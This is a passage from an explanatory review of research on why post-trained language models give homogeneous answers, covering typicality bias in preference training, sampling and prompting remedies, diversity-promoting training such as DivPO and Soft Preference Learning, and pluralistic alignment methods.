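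- The result depends on the prompt. When three well-known metaphors came first, Llama 3.1 chose a river 82 per cent of the time. After three less conventional ones, it did so only 27 per cent of the time, and no other image took its place.
- The continuations of the bare phrase were messy, and the program that extracted the images sometimes failed on them, which may have exaggerated their variety.
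- "Happy to help" is typical of chatbots, and recent pretraining data may include text that chatbots wrote. Some of the favourites could then come from the post-training of earlier models. Fortier and colleagues suggest something similar to explain why Qwen3 converged with less prompting than the others.
- They did not analyse the pretraining data in depth. A preliminary check found that how often an image occurs there does not by itself predict convergence.

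### Why preference training would narrow answers

The rival account is that preference training itself reduces variety. Its usual objective rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage. For a given prompt, training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities π depart from the reference model's probabilities π_ref, and is zero when they are identical. The optimum has a known form:

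π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here y is a possible answer, π_ref(y) is its probability in the reference model and r(y) is its reward. β sets the strength of the penalty, and π*(y) is the answer's probability in a perfectly trained model. The sign ∝ means the values must still be scaled to add up to 1. DPO aims for the same optimum without training a separate reward model.

The ratio of probabilities between two answers with the same reward does not change. If one answer's reward is higher by β, the ratio shifts in its favour by a factor of about 2.7, and if it is higher by 3β, by a factor of 20. When β is small, slight differences in reward can therefore concentrate nearly all the probability on a few answers. This would be harmless if rewards depended only on quality, because equally good answers would keep their relative shares.

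Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that rewards do not track quality alone, because raters favour familiar text. They call this typicality bias and base it on findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have met before and to believe what is easy to read. Leaving out a noise term that later cancels, they write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

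The first term is the answer's real merit, and α is the strength of the bias. The logarithm of the answer's probability in a base model stands in for familiarity, because such a model gives higher probability to text like its training data. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive bias makes γ greater than 1. Among equally good answers, the last factor is constant, so training raises each answer's share to the power γ and rescales the results. Suppose three equally good answers have shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and γ is 3. The cubes of the shares are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16. Dividing each cube by this total gives new shares of about 78, 17 and 5 per cent, and the effective number of answers falls from 2.8 to 1.9. Raters' mild preference for the familiar could therefore make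 a common answer dominant.

### Checking the derivation and the estimate

The algebra is correct, but it uses π_ref for two models that usually differ. Familiarity comes from the base model, whereas the penalty is normally measured against the fine-tuned model. With separate terms for each, the optimum among equally good answers is proportional to π_fine-tuned(y) · π_base(y)^(α/β). This narrows the answers if both models favour the same ones, but it is no longer a power of one distribution. The formula also requires a penalty, which the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 3 does not have.

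To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, so the researchers could test whether the more typical one was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B to measure typicality and at 0.65 using GLM 4.5. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical had 42 to 47 per cent higher odds of being rated more helpful.

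These values can't go straight into the formula for γ, because the formula is derived using the log-probability of the whole answer, while the regression in *Verbalized Sampling* uses the average per token (a word or part of a word). For an answer of 100 tokens, the whole log-probability is 100 times the average, so the matching α is 0.0057 rather than 0.57. If β were 0.1, γ would be 6.7 with the uncorrected value and about 1.06 with the corrected one. A γ of 1.06 would change shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent to 51, 30 and 19. For a ten-token metaphor, γ would be about 1.6. The estimate is therefore evidence that a bias exists, but it doesn't show that the bias is strong enough to make long answers collapse.

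Some of the raters' apparent bias may also be good judgement. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and a base model may assign higher probability to well-organised text. In a second test, five base models assigned higher probability to the preferred answer in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs from four datasets, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of those datasets, so the pattern is not limited to human raters.

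### How the accounts fit together

The two accounts are compatible because the optimum depends on π_ref, and Fortier and colleagues describe what π_ref already looks like. After pretraining, a model may already favour certain answers in some contexts. Fine-tuning then makes one of those contexts the default, and preference training makes the answers favoured there even more likely.

This combination explains why DPO had such uneven effects. If fine-tuning has already left shares of 95, 3 and 2 per cent, a γ of 3 lowers the effective number only from about 1.26 to 1.00, much less than the fall from 2.8 to 1.9. That matches OLMo 3, where Think lost 4 points under DPO and Instruct lost 23. It also matches the larger effect of DPO in Tülu 3, whose answers were more varied after fine-tuning. But sharpening cannot be the whole explanation, because raising shares to a power never changes which answer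 is most common, and in Llama 3.1 the most common image for language changed from a bridge in the base model with the assistant prompt to a map after fine-tuning.

The accounts imply different remedies. If the favourites come from pretraining, unbiased raters would at best return the model to its fine-tuned state, which may already be narrow. Developers would need to change the pretraining data, or alter the fine-tuning data on a larger scale than Fortier and colleagues tried. If preference training causes most of the narrowing, developers could subtract familiarity from the reward or raise β, though a higher β also limits how much the model improves. Karouzos and colleagues emphasise the fine-tuning data and advise against relying on one or two models to write the examples.

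These causes also affect how much variety a group gains from mixing models. Similar pretraining data would lead models from several companies to favour the same answers, and raters who reward familiar text would reinforce those answers in all of them. Narrow fine-tuning data could instead make each model repetitive in its own way, and combining models would then restore some variety.

It also matters whether post-training erases alternative answers or only makes them unlikely. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped Think from reasoning before it answered, variety did not recover. They concluded that changes at the time of use are not enough, but they tested only this one. In Tülu 3 70B, the diversity of ordinary answers fell from 22.5 per cent in the base model to 5.3 per cent after DPO. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for several answers with their probabilities, diversity stayed at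 about 15 per cent, so many of the alternatives were evidently still available.

To separate the causes, researchers could train two copies of one fine-tuned model on different preference data. In the first dataset, the preferred answers would be more familiar than the rejected ones, as they tend to be now, and in the second, both would be equally familiar. If typicality bias causes the narrowing, the second copy should keep nearly all of its variety among equally good answers. Researchers could also plot the log-probabilities of such answers after training against those before. The slope estimates γ directly, and under this theory γ − 1 should halve when β doubles. Testing the role of pretraining would require a base model trained only on text from before chatbots were common. If that model still compared time to a river whenever it had to answer as an assistant, its preference for that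 metaphor could not have come from earlier chatbots.

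## Restoring variety within a single model

Post-training appears to make many alternative answers unlikely without erasing them, so it may be possible to bring them back. Sampling rules change only how software draws words from the model's probabilities. Prompts change the probabilities by changing the text the model continues, and further training changes the model itself.

### Raising the temperature

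At temperature T, the software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 2, it takes the square root of each probability, so a word that was 100 times as likely as another becomes 10 times as likely.

Suppose a model has written "Time is a" and gives "river" a 90 per cent chance of being the next word and "thief" a 9 per cent chance. It spreads the remaining 1 per cent evenly over 10,000 other words, so each has a one-in-a-million chance. One of them, "glacier", would make a good and unusual metaphor, but most of the others would make no sense.

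| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 90% | 43.7% | 8.4% |
| thief | 9% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| glacier | 0.0001% | 0.005% | 0.009% |
| the 9,999 others | 1% | 46.9% | 88.9% |

The probabilities become much flatter, but "glacier" still comes up only about once in 11,000 draws, because every nonsensical word gains as much probability as it does.

Real models behave similarly. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, give the example of a sentence about rainbows whose next word should be "light". At temperature 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3 per cent, and the six words they list have a combined probability of 99.9 per cent. At temperature 3, "light" falls to 34.4 per cent, and words outside the six account for nearly half of the total. Errors accumulate over a long answer because each word is another random draw. On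 school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 30 per cent at temperature 0.7 to 18 per cent at 1 and zero at 1.5.

Raising the temperature also adds little variety when every option makes sense but the model strongly prefers one. The slides for *SimpleStrat* report that a model playing rock, paper, scissors chose rock 99 times in 100. If the other two options were equally likely, the model would still choose rock 88 per cent of the time at temperature 2. *SimpleStrat* instead uses stratified sampling, which draws separately from different parts of the range of answers. Its slides claim up to five times better coverage of the valid answers.

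### Cutting off unlikely words

Several sampling rules try to make high temperatures usable by removing unlikely words before the draw. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the likeliest words, and top-p keeps the likeliest words up to a set total probability. Min-p, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced, adapts to how confident the model is:

1. Find the probability of the likeliest word.
2. Multiply it by a base threshold, usually 0.05 to 0.1.
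3. Discard every word whose probability is below the result.
4. Rescale the remaining probabilities and draw.

In the example at temperature 2, a base threshold of 0.1 gives a cut-off of 0.84 per cent. Only "river" and "thief" remain, with probabilities of 76 and 24 per cent. The cut-off removes "glacier" along with the nonsense. Min-p can make the second most likely answer more common, but it cannot do the same for an answer that the model rates as unlikely as the nonsense.

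The evidence that min-p protects coherence is better than the evidence that it adds variety. In the same mathematics test at temperature 1.5, Mistral 7B answered 18 per cent of problems correctly with min-p and less than 1 per cent with top-p. Nguyen and colleagues also reported that people rated min-p's output higher for quality and diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed those ratings and found that the original analysis had left out a third of them, the scores for ordinary sampling. They ran 12 tests, comparing min-p with ordinary sampling and with top-p on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Five tests significantly favoured min-p before correction for multiple testing. After correction only one did, for quality at temperature 3, so no advantage in diversity remained significant.

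Min-p may still have some effect on variety. Its average score was at least slightly higher in all 12 comparisons, and a study with 53 participants could be too small to detect a small benefit. Nguyen and colleagues ran a second human study in response, which found advantages for min-p mainly at settings where all the samplers scored worse than at other settings.

Two papers also raise more general doubts about sampling rules. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* argues that a model's internal states become confined to a small region during generation, so rules based only on word probabilities cannot reliably help. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which, after post-training, the answers to a question all had the same meaning for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in the TruthfulQA test, and it attributes this to the learned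 probabilities. TruthfulQA is about factual truth, though, so some of this agreement is desirable.

### Asking for several answers at once

When a user asks a model for one joke about coffee in several separate conversations, it tends to give the same joke each time because it can't see its earlier answers. If the user asks for five jokes in one request, each new joke depends on those already written, and the model assigns a low probability to a list that repeats itself. Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, call asking for several answers at once enumeration, and distinguish it from an iterative method, in which the model produces one answer at a time with the earlier ones in its prompt.

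Zhang and colleagues add probabilities to the list and call the method verbalized sampling:

1. The prompt asks for five responses, each with a numerical probability, sampled at random from the full distribution. A variant asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10.
2. The model writes the responses and a number for each. These numbers are part of its text and are not the probabilities that the sampling software uses.
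3. Software repeats the request if the task needs more answers.
4. If the task needs only one answer, software picks one of the candidates at random, either evenly or in proportion to the stated probabilities.

The idea is that each kind of prompt has its own most likely reply. When a prompt asks for one joke, the most likely reply is the joke the model gives most often. When it asks for several jokes with their probabilities, the most likely reply should be a list that resembles the variety the model learned in pretraining. In one check, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave for US state names closely matched how often those names occur in a large collection of training text (a KL divergence of 0.12). Direct requests kept producing a few states, such as California and Texas.

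Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of direct prompting across poems, stories and jokes. People also rated how different the answers in each pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Prompt | Jokes | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.83 | 1.90 | 2.74 |
| List of answers | 2.93 | 2.07 | 2.76 |
| List with probabilities | 3.01 | 2.39 | 3.06 |

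The list alone accounts for nearly all of the gain for jokes but almost none for stories, where the gain comes from asking for probabilities.

The raters judged variety, and a language model judged quality. By its scores, asking for a list and using standard verbalized sampling both lowered quality, more so in smaller models. Two longer versions of verbalized sampling improved quality in larger models. One has the model reason first, and the other spreads the request over several turns. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. Very long lists reduced quality, so Zhang and colleagues usually asked for only five answers at a time.

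Variety also proved useful when judged by accuracy rather than taste. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 mathematics problems with each type of prompt, then fine-tuned smaller models on each set. The smaller models' average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 32.8 per cent beforehand. It fell to 30.6 per cent after training on problems from direct requests, but rose to 34.3 per cent with problems from lists and 36.1 per cent with those from standard verbalized sampling.

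*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) is less favourable to the method. For simple questions, it measured how much of the range of valid answers each prompt covered. The table shows coverage after 100 answers.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Request for all answers | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| Request for all answers, with probabilities | 87.2% | 93.8% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 77.6% | 89.3% |

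When answers are short and easy to list, simply asking for all of them works about as well as also asking for their probabilities, or better. The probabilities seem to matter more in longer creative writing, where the stories in a plain list may differ in detail but share a plot.

### Personas, and whether prompting is enough

A persona prompt describes a speaker before making the request, so that the model continues the text as that speaker would. The main test of a persona prompt here comes from a dispute over whether prompts can restore variety at all.

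Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling with a base threshold of 0.1 and a temperature of 2. Fewer pairs of answers from the same model exceeded a similarity of 0.9, but 81 per cent of pairs still exceeded 0.7 and most exceeded 0.8. They concluded that solutions were needed in training.

In their critique of *Artificial Hivemind*, Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampler, min-p, is not evidence about other samplers or about prompts. The test also did not include changes to training, which might have worked better. Citing *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, they add that nobody had shown that min-p increases diversity, so its failure was uninformative.

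They then tested prompts directly. Using the same 15 models and 12 metaphor topics as before, they collected 50 answers from each model for each topic and wording. Besides the plain request, they used five rewordings chosen in advance:

- a request for a "creative" metaphor
- a request for an original and memorable metaphor that avoids clichés
- a request for inspiration from an unexpected domain
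- a persona, "a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés"
- an instruction to consider what most models would write and then do something different

The researchers used three embedding-based measures of variety, each applied at three levels (within models, between models and across all answers together). Each rewording produced more varied answers than the plain request in 80 to 92 per cent of the 108 combinations of topic, measure and level. The poet persona had the largest effect. The table shows this effect for effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the answers spread over.

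| Level | Plain request | Poet persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one model | 17.4 | 28.9 | +66% |
| Between the models' average answers | 6.5 | 8.1 | +26% |
| All answers together | 43.7 | 120.2 | +175% |

These figures overstate how much the variety of ideas increased. By effective rank, a single model's answers about time are the second most varied of the 12 topics, even though four-fifths of all the answers about time use the image of a river. Those answers differ slightly in many directions, and effective rank counts the directions regardless of how far the answers spread. The average distance between answers avoids this problem, and it also rose within models and across the whole pool, but not between models.

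To look at ideas directly, Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model assign each sampled answer to one core idea. Under the strongest rewordings, the share of the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers that could be classified. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but the increase was not statistically significant. An idea counted only if it appeared in at least 10 of the 100 answers sampled for a topic, so this measure would miss growth in rare ideas. The share of answers that fitted no category roughly doubled, from 20 per cent to between 39 and 45 per cent. Some of those answers may have been original and others merely obscure. The researchers did not measure quality, so it is unknown whether the rewordings made the answers worse.

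The experiment can't isolate the effect of a persona either, because the poet prompt also includes instructions to be surprising and avoid clichés. A persona without those instructions, such as an accountant or a farmer, might add less variety or might bring in different subject matter.

Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the min-p test could not show that prompts fail. Their own results show that prompts can make a model's favourite answer less dominant, but not yet that prompts add many new answers. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, an earlier study of book reviews and computer code, found that simple changes to sampling or prompts were not enough to restore variety. The two sides have moved closer. Jiang and colleagues now describe both changes at the time of use and training as important parts of the solution. They include training mainly because it would not leave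 the work to users. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that companies can add such prompts without involving users.

### Training that rewards differences

There is direct evidence that training can help. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed how DPO selects its pairs of better and worse answers. Their method, DivPO, has five steps:

1. Sample many answers to each prompt from the model.
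2. Score them with a reward model.
3. Put the answers near the top of the score range in a good pool and those near the bottom in a bad pool. A setting called ρ determines how much of the range each pool covers.
4. Choose the most unusual answer in the good pool and the least unusual answer in the bad pool.
5. Train the model to prefer the first to the second, as in ordinary DPO.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 0.3. The good pool contains answers that score at least 7, and the bad pool those that score 3 or less. Ordinary DPO typically pairs the answer that scored 10 with the one that scored 0. If most of the good answers compare time to a river and one with a score of 8 compares it to a glacier, DivPO selects the glacier answer as the preferred one. It can measure how unusual an answer is by the model's own probability for it, by how common its words are in the pool, or by another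 language model's rating.

Lanchantin and colleagues first had models invent people with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Llama 3.1 8B named more than 10 per cent of them Astrid. In 10,000 attempts per model, the number of distinct names, cities and jobs averaged 8.5 per cent of the valid answers after DPO and 54.1 per cent after the best version of DivPO. Nearly all the answers from both models were valid. But this was an easy case, because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same single prompt.

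In a second task, models wrote five keywords for a story with a given title, and were tested on new titles. With ρ at 0.3, DivPO produced 74.6 per cent more distinct words than DPO, but its average score from the reward model was 6.4 per cent lower. Compared with the original Llama model, it produced 13.6 per cent more distinct words and its average score was 39.6 per cent higher.

The third test used ordinary requests from chatbot users for training. A model then judged answers to a standard set of instructions against GPT-4 Turbo's.

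| Model | Distinct words | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 1,393 | 25.2% | 2,643 |
| After DPO | 995 | 38.8% | 1,915 |
| After DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 1,455 | 42.5% | 2,138 |
| After DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 1,910 | 32.8% | 3,878 |

At a ρ of 0.4, DivPO used 46 per cent more distinct words than DPO but only 4 per cent more than the original model, so on ordinary requests it mostly prevented a loss of variety. At 0.5, the good pool includes mediocre answers and quality falls. The number of distinct words rises, but so does length, and longer answers usually contain more distinct words. Counting distinct words also measures vocabulary, so this test doesn't show whether the answers differed more in meaning.

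DivPO can only reward answers that the model already produces, so an image that never appears in the sample cannot be chosen. It also requires pairs of answers, and Lanchantin and colleagues note that it does not work with some other common forms of reinforcement learning. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* instead proposes Soft Preference Learning, which changes the penalty in preference training.

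*CreativityNeuro* (2026) adjusts the weights of a finished model, which are the numbers set by training. It tested six models on a creativity task that asks for words as unrelated to one another as possible. Before the adjustment, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5 per cent of its output on average. The adjustment lowered this share by 10.2 percentage points and raised the entropy of the vocabulary by 0.59, which multiplies the effective number of words by about 1.8.

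### The same range in every model

A model can become less repetitive and still produce the same ideas as competing models. Suppose two models each use one metaphor for time, and a remedy gets each to use five equally often. The effective number of metaphors across both models is then five if they use the same ones, and ten if they share none. Researchers studying only one of the models could not tell which outcome had occurred.

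There are reasons to expect the first outcome. Verbalized sampling aims to recover the variety a model learned in pretraining, but Fortier and colleagues found that base models from different developers already favour some of the same images. In the tests for *CreativityNeuro*, "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three model families before any adjustment. The prompts that Schaeffer and colleagues tried mostly increased variety within each model, with a weaker effect on differences between models. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that existing methods soon repeat themselves or give users who ask similar questions the same type of creativity.

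Even within a shared range, fewer users would receive the same metaphor if answers varied more, but someone has to apply the remedy. Few people who want one metaphor will ask for five with probabilities, and Jiang and colleagues point out that min-p is not widely used. Companies could build these prompts into their products, though they would have to generate several answers for each one they show. Training such as DivPO requires the extra work before release and then affects every answer, including those to people who never thought to ask for something different.

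## Aligning a model to one set of values or to several

A model that uses a wide range of metaphors may still take the same side every time it answers a disputed question of values. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer an answer that supports a higher minimum wage and 40 per cent prefer one that opposes it. Standard preference training can produce a model that almost always supports the increase. Researchers have responded by changing what the training rewards and whose preferences it uses.

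### How one reward amplifies a majority

Preference training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

For a 60–40 split, the fitted difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Putting it into the optimum for training with a KL penalty β gives

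odds of A = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the first factor is 1. The trained model then gives A 60 per cent of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the odds of A are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives A 98.3 per cent of the time.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* shows in Proposition 3.1 that the optimum for two answers is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β), where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of giving answer y and p is the share of raters who prefer it. According to the paper, developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises each answer's share to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, an 80–20 split among raters becomes 99.9999 per cent against 0.0001 per cent if the reference model gives both answers equal probability.

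Setting β to 1 would not solve the problem, because the model's starting point also matters. If the reference model gives A only 20 per cent of the time, training at β = 1 raises this to 27 per cent, well short of the raters' 60. At β = 0.1 it reaches 93.5 per cent. β controls both how strongly training sharpens the raters' preferences and how closely the model stays to the reference model.

Sharpening is useful when raters' disagreement is noise. If a question has a correct answer and raters make random mistakes, a model that follows the majority will be right more often than one that reproduces the mistakes. Raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and much of that was probably noise. But the training data often can't show whether raters disagree by mistake or because their values differ. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment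 From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that if each rater makes only one comparison, the data look the same whether everyone is indifferent or the population is evenly split between strong opposing views.

### When there are more than two answers

With three or more answers, a single reward may not favour the majority's first choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a separate reward for every answer, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores an option by how often voters prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

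Suppose 55 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 45 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Support against each rival | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% against B, 55% against C | 55% |
| B | 45% against A, 100% against C | 72.5% |
| C | 45% against A, 0% against B | 22.5% |

B gets the highest reward even though most raters prefer A to B. If the three answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the trained model gives B 99.5 per cent of the time, so the majority's favourite and the minority's objection to it both nearly disappear. *Diverse Preference Learning* extends its proposition to several answers, but the extension does not cover this case because it assumes that one set of rewards can reproduce every pairwise split.

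Whether this is a fault depends on the question. B is acceptable to everyone, which is often what people want from a compromise. But critics of the Borda count have traditionally objected that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

The count also depends on how many versions of each answer the raters see. Raters normally compare answers written by a model, and a model's answers tend to be similar. If the candidates in the example included nine paraphrases of B, with raters split evenly between them, B's average would fall to 54.5 per cent and A would win, even though the raters' preferences were unchanged. Homogeneous candidates can therefore distort the reward used to train the next model. Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to answers that have many near-duplicates, but how well this works depends on the chosen measure of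 similarity.

Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that does not use a reward. It looks for a model whose answers raters prefer at least as often as those of any rival model. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the resulting model gives a mixture of all three. But if a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, Nash learning without a penalty gives that answer every time. In the earlier example that answer is A, so the method changes the winner but still never gives the answer the minority prefers.

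### Soft Preference Learning

*Diverse Preference Learning* traces the amplification to the KL penalty, which combines two quantities. The cross-entropy is high when the new model gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely, and the entropy is high when the new model spreads its probability widely. The KL divergence is the first minus the second. Soft Preference Learning gives each its own setting and maximises

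average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

For two answers the optimum becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

In ordinary preference training, α equals β. The table shows how often the trained model would give A after a 60–40 split, with β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities.

| α | Share of A |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary training) | 98.3% |
| 0.2 | 88.4% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% |
| 1 | 60% |

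Separating the settings also reduces the influence of the reference model. If that model gives A 20 per cent of the time, training with α = 1 and β = 0.1 raises the share to 57 per cent, while ordinary training with β = 1 raises it to 27 per cent.

The ratio α/β acts as a temperature for whole answers instead of single words. Flattening the probabilities of whole answers still leaves the best one most likely.

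In the paper's tests on Mistral 7B, Soft Preference Learning traded off quality and diversity better than DPO at raised temperatures on all nine pairs of measures. It beat every sampling rule tested, including min-p, on six of the nine. Models also wrote 32 answers to each of 60 political statements. Soft Preference Learning at α/β = 2 produced about the same spread of opinions on a typical statement as DPO at temperature 1.4, but DPO's text was partly garbled while Soft Preference Learning's remained coherent.

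The results in mathematics were mixed. The table shows how often at least one attempt at a school problem was correct, with the problems grouped by how many attempts a similar model had needed.

| Method | Hard, 1 attempt | Hard, 128 attempts | Medium, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.4% | 48.8% | 85.3% |
| DPO, temperature 1.1 | 1.2% | 54.1% | 80.2% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α/β = 1.1 | 1.2% | 58.3% | 81.1% |

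More varied attempts helped on hard problems when there were many tries, but did some harm elsewhere. With min-p added, DPO did best on these problems and Soft Preference Learning on an even harder set.

In theory, the method gives proportional representation at α = 1, which is a whole-answer temperature of 10 when β is 0.1. In practice, it worked best at much lower values of α, because quality declined as α rose. The experiments show that the method widens the range of opinions, but they did not compare that range with the opinions of any real population.

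### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

A wider range of answers is not necessarily a representative one. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three aims for a model that serves people with different values, an approach known as pluralistic alignment. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the aims with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets:

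- Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable views. The model would explain the case for expanding them broadly, for expanding them with exemptions and for leaving things as they are.
- Steerable pluralism means following a view that someone specifies. Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model would answer from that standpoint.
- Distributional pluralism means matching a population. If 50, 30 and 20 per cent of residents held the three positions, the model would give them in those proportions over many answers.

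The aims can conflict. A model whose answers match the spread of views in a population gives each user one view at random, and may contradict itself when asked again. With a 60–40 split, two answers to the same question would disagree 48 per cent of the time. An answer that sets out all the reasonable views avoids this but doesn't show how common each view is.

Each aim also needs its own evidence. For the range of views, Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring how many of the views people hold appear in the answer, and how many of the views in the answer are held by people. Without the second measure, a model could improve its score by inventing positions. For steering, a change in the answer is not enough to show success, since the model may have moved towards a stereotype of the group.

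A model can match a population's overall opinions while being wrong about the groups within it. Suppose two groups of equal size support a policy at 80 and 20 per cent, and a model swaps the two figures. Its overall estimate of 50 per cent is correct, but its estimate for each group is off by 60 points. A model can also leave out a small minority's view and still match the population closely. If people split 70, 20 and 10 per cent across three views and the model splits 70, 30 and 0, it misplaces only a tenth of the probability but omits a view held by one person in ten.

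Wu and Bodhwani classified 29 papers by aim and by the people whose views the model was supposed to reflect. Of the 38 resulting entries, 18 concern matching a distribution, 16 concern steering and only 4 concern presenting a range of views.

### How groups' preferences enter training

One approach is to learn a separate reward for each group and then combine them. How the rewards are combined matters as much as learning them separately. Suppose 60 per cent of people rate answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the other 40 per cent rate A at 0 and B at 1. Both groups rate a compromise, C, at 0.55.

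| Objective | Answer after training |
|---|---|
| Highest average reward | A every time |
| Highest reward for the worst-off group | C every time |
| Match people's first choices | A 60%, B 40% |

A max-min objective maximises the reward of the worst-off group. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed one for language models, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024. It stops a majority from ignoring a minority, but it doesn't necessarily preserve variety. In this example, it produces as uniform a model as maximising the average reward does. Without the compromise, it would give A and B equally often, which overrepresents the smaller group.

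A mixture keeps several models or rewards and gives each a weight. In Modular Pluralism, by Feng and colleagues, language models representing different communities produce answers that another model combines. Wu and Bodhwani note that weights based on population shares make sense only if the components correspond to real parts of the population. With equal weights, splitting one viewpoint into two components increases its influence even though no one's opinion has changed. Changing the weights cannot restore a view that is missing from every component.

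Distributional training teaches a model to match the share of people who chose each answer. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained the small model Llama 3.2 1B on the results of US opinion surveys. The error was the average distance that probability would have to move along the answer scale to match the survey. On questions not used in training, it was 0.22 for the original model and 0.13 for the trained model. Using the best single temperature instead of training reduced the error only to 0.17, because temperature cannot change which answer is most likely.

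The training had unexpected side effects. Training on opinion surveys made the model do worse on a test of general knowledge. A second model, which Jo trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, did better on that test but wrote worse stories and jokes. It stopped partway through about one story in three, and its jokes often had no punchline. These results come from one very small model, so larger ones may behave differently.

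Steering can work without any training. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, put examples of a group's opinions in the prompt and had a model infer those opinions instead of asking people:

1. Software gives each question a random answer on behalf of the group.
2. It changes answers one at a time and mostly keeps the changes that make the whole set more coherent, meaning that a base model can better predict each answer from the others.
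3. The final set goes into the prompt, and the model answers new questions as a member of the group.

With Llama 3.1 70B, the inferred examples worked about as well as real survey answers. The model predicted a country's most common answer 71.7 per cent of the time with inferred examples and 71.2 per cent with real ones. For US political groups the figures were 81.9 and 81.0 per cent. With examples that were just as accurate but less coherent, the model scored about eight percentage points lower on both tests.

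The benefit varied by country. Compared with a prompt without examples, accuracy rose substantially for Turkey and Jordan, did not rise significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and fell for Brazil. Mahbub and colleagues found that people's answers to the questions the model was least certain about helped more than the same number of answers to arbitrary questions. The test counts only each country's most common answer as correct. A model could score 100 per cent while treating a country split 55–45 as if everyone there agreed, so a high score does not show that the model has preserved disagreement within a country.

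### Wider preference data

None of these methods can learn a preference that the data does not contain. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the study behind Community Alignment, a preference dataset. The study compared 21 models with 15,000 people in five countries and found significantly less variation in preferences among the models. This limits what raters can express, because if every answer on offer takes the same position, recruiting more varied raters will not reveal who would have preferred a different one. The Community Alignment team therefore proposed sampling methods that make the candidate answers more diverse.

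How researchers handle disagreement also matters. Ali and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings of model answers on gender-related topics from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. On 85 per cent of the answers, people rating the same quality gave different scores. Men rated answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent higher for emotional awareness than White participants did.

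Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on different versions of these ratings. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than training on the majority's rating. Training on the full five-point scale reduced it about 22 per cent more than training on a yes-or-no version. Some of the first gain may come from having more data, because each answer had about three ratings and a majority vote leaves only one.

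### Moral limits, safety and consistency

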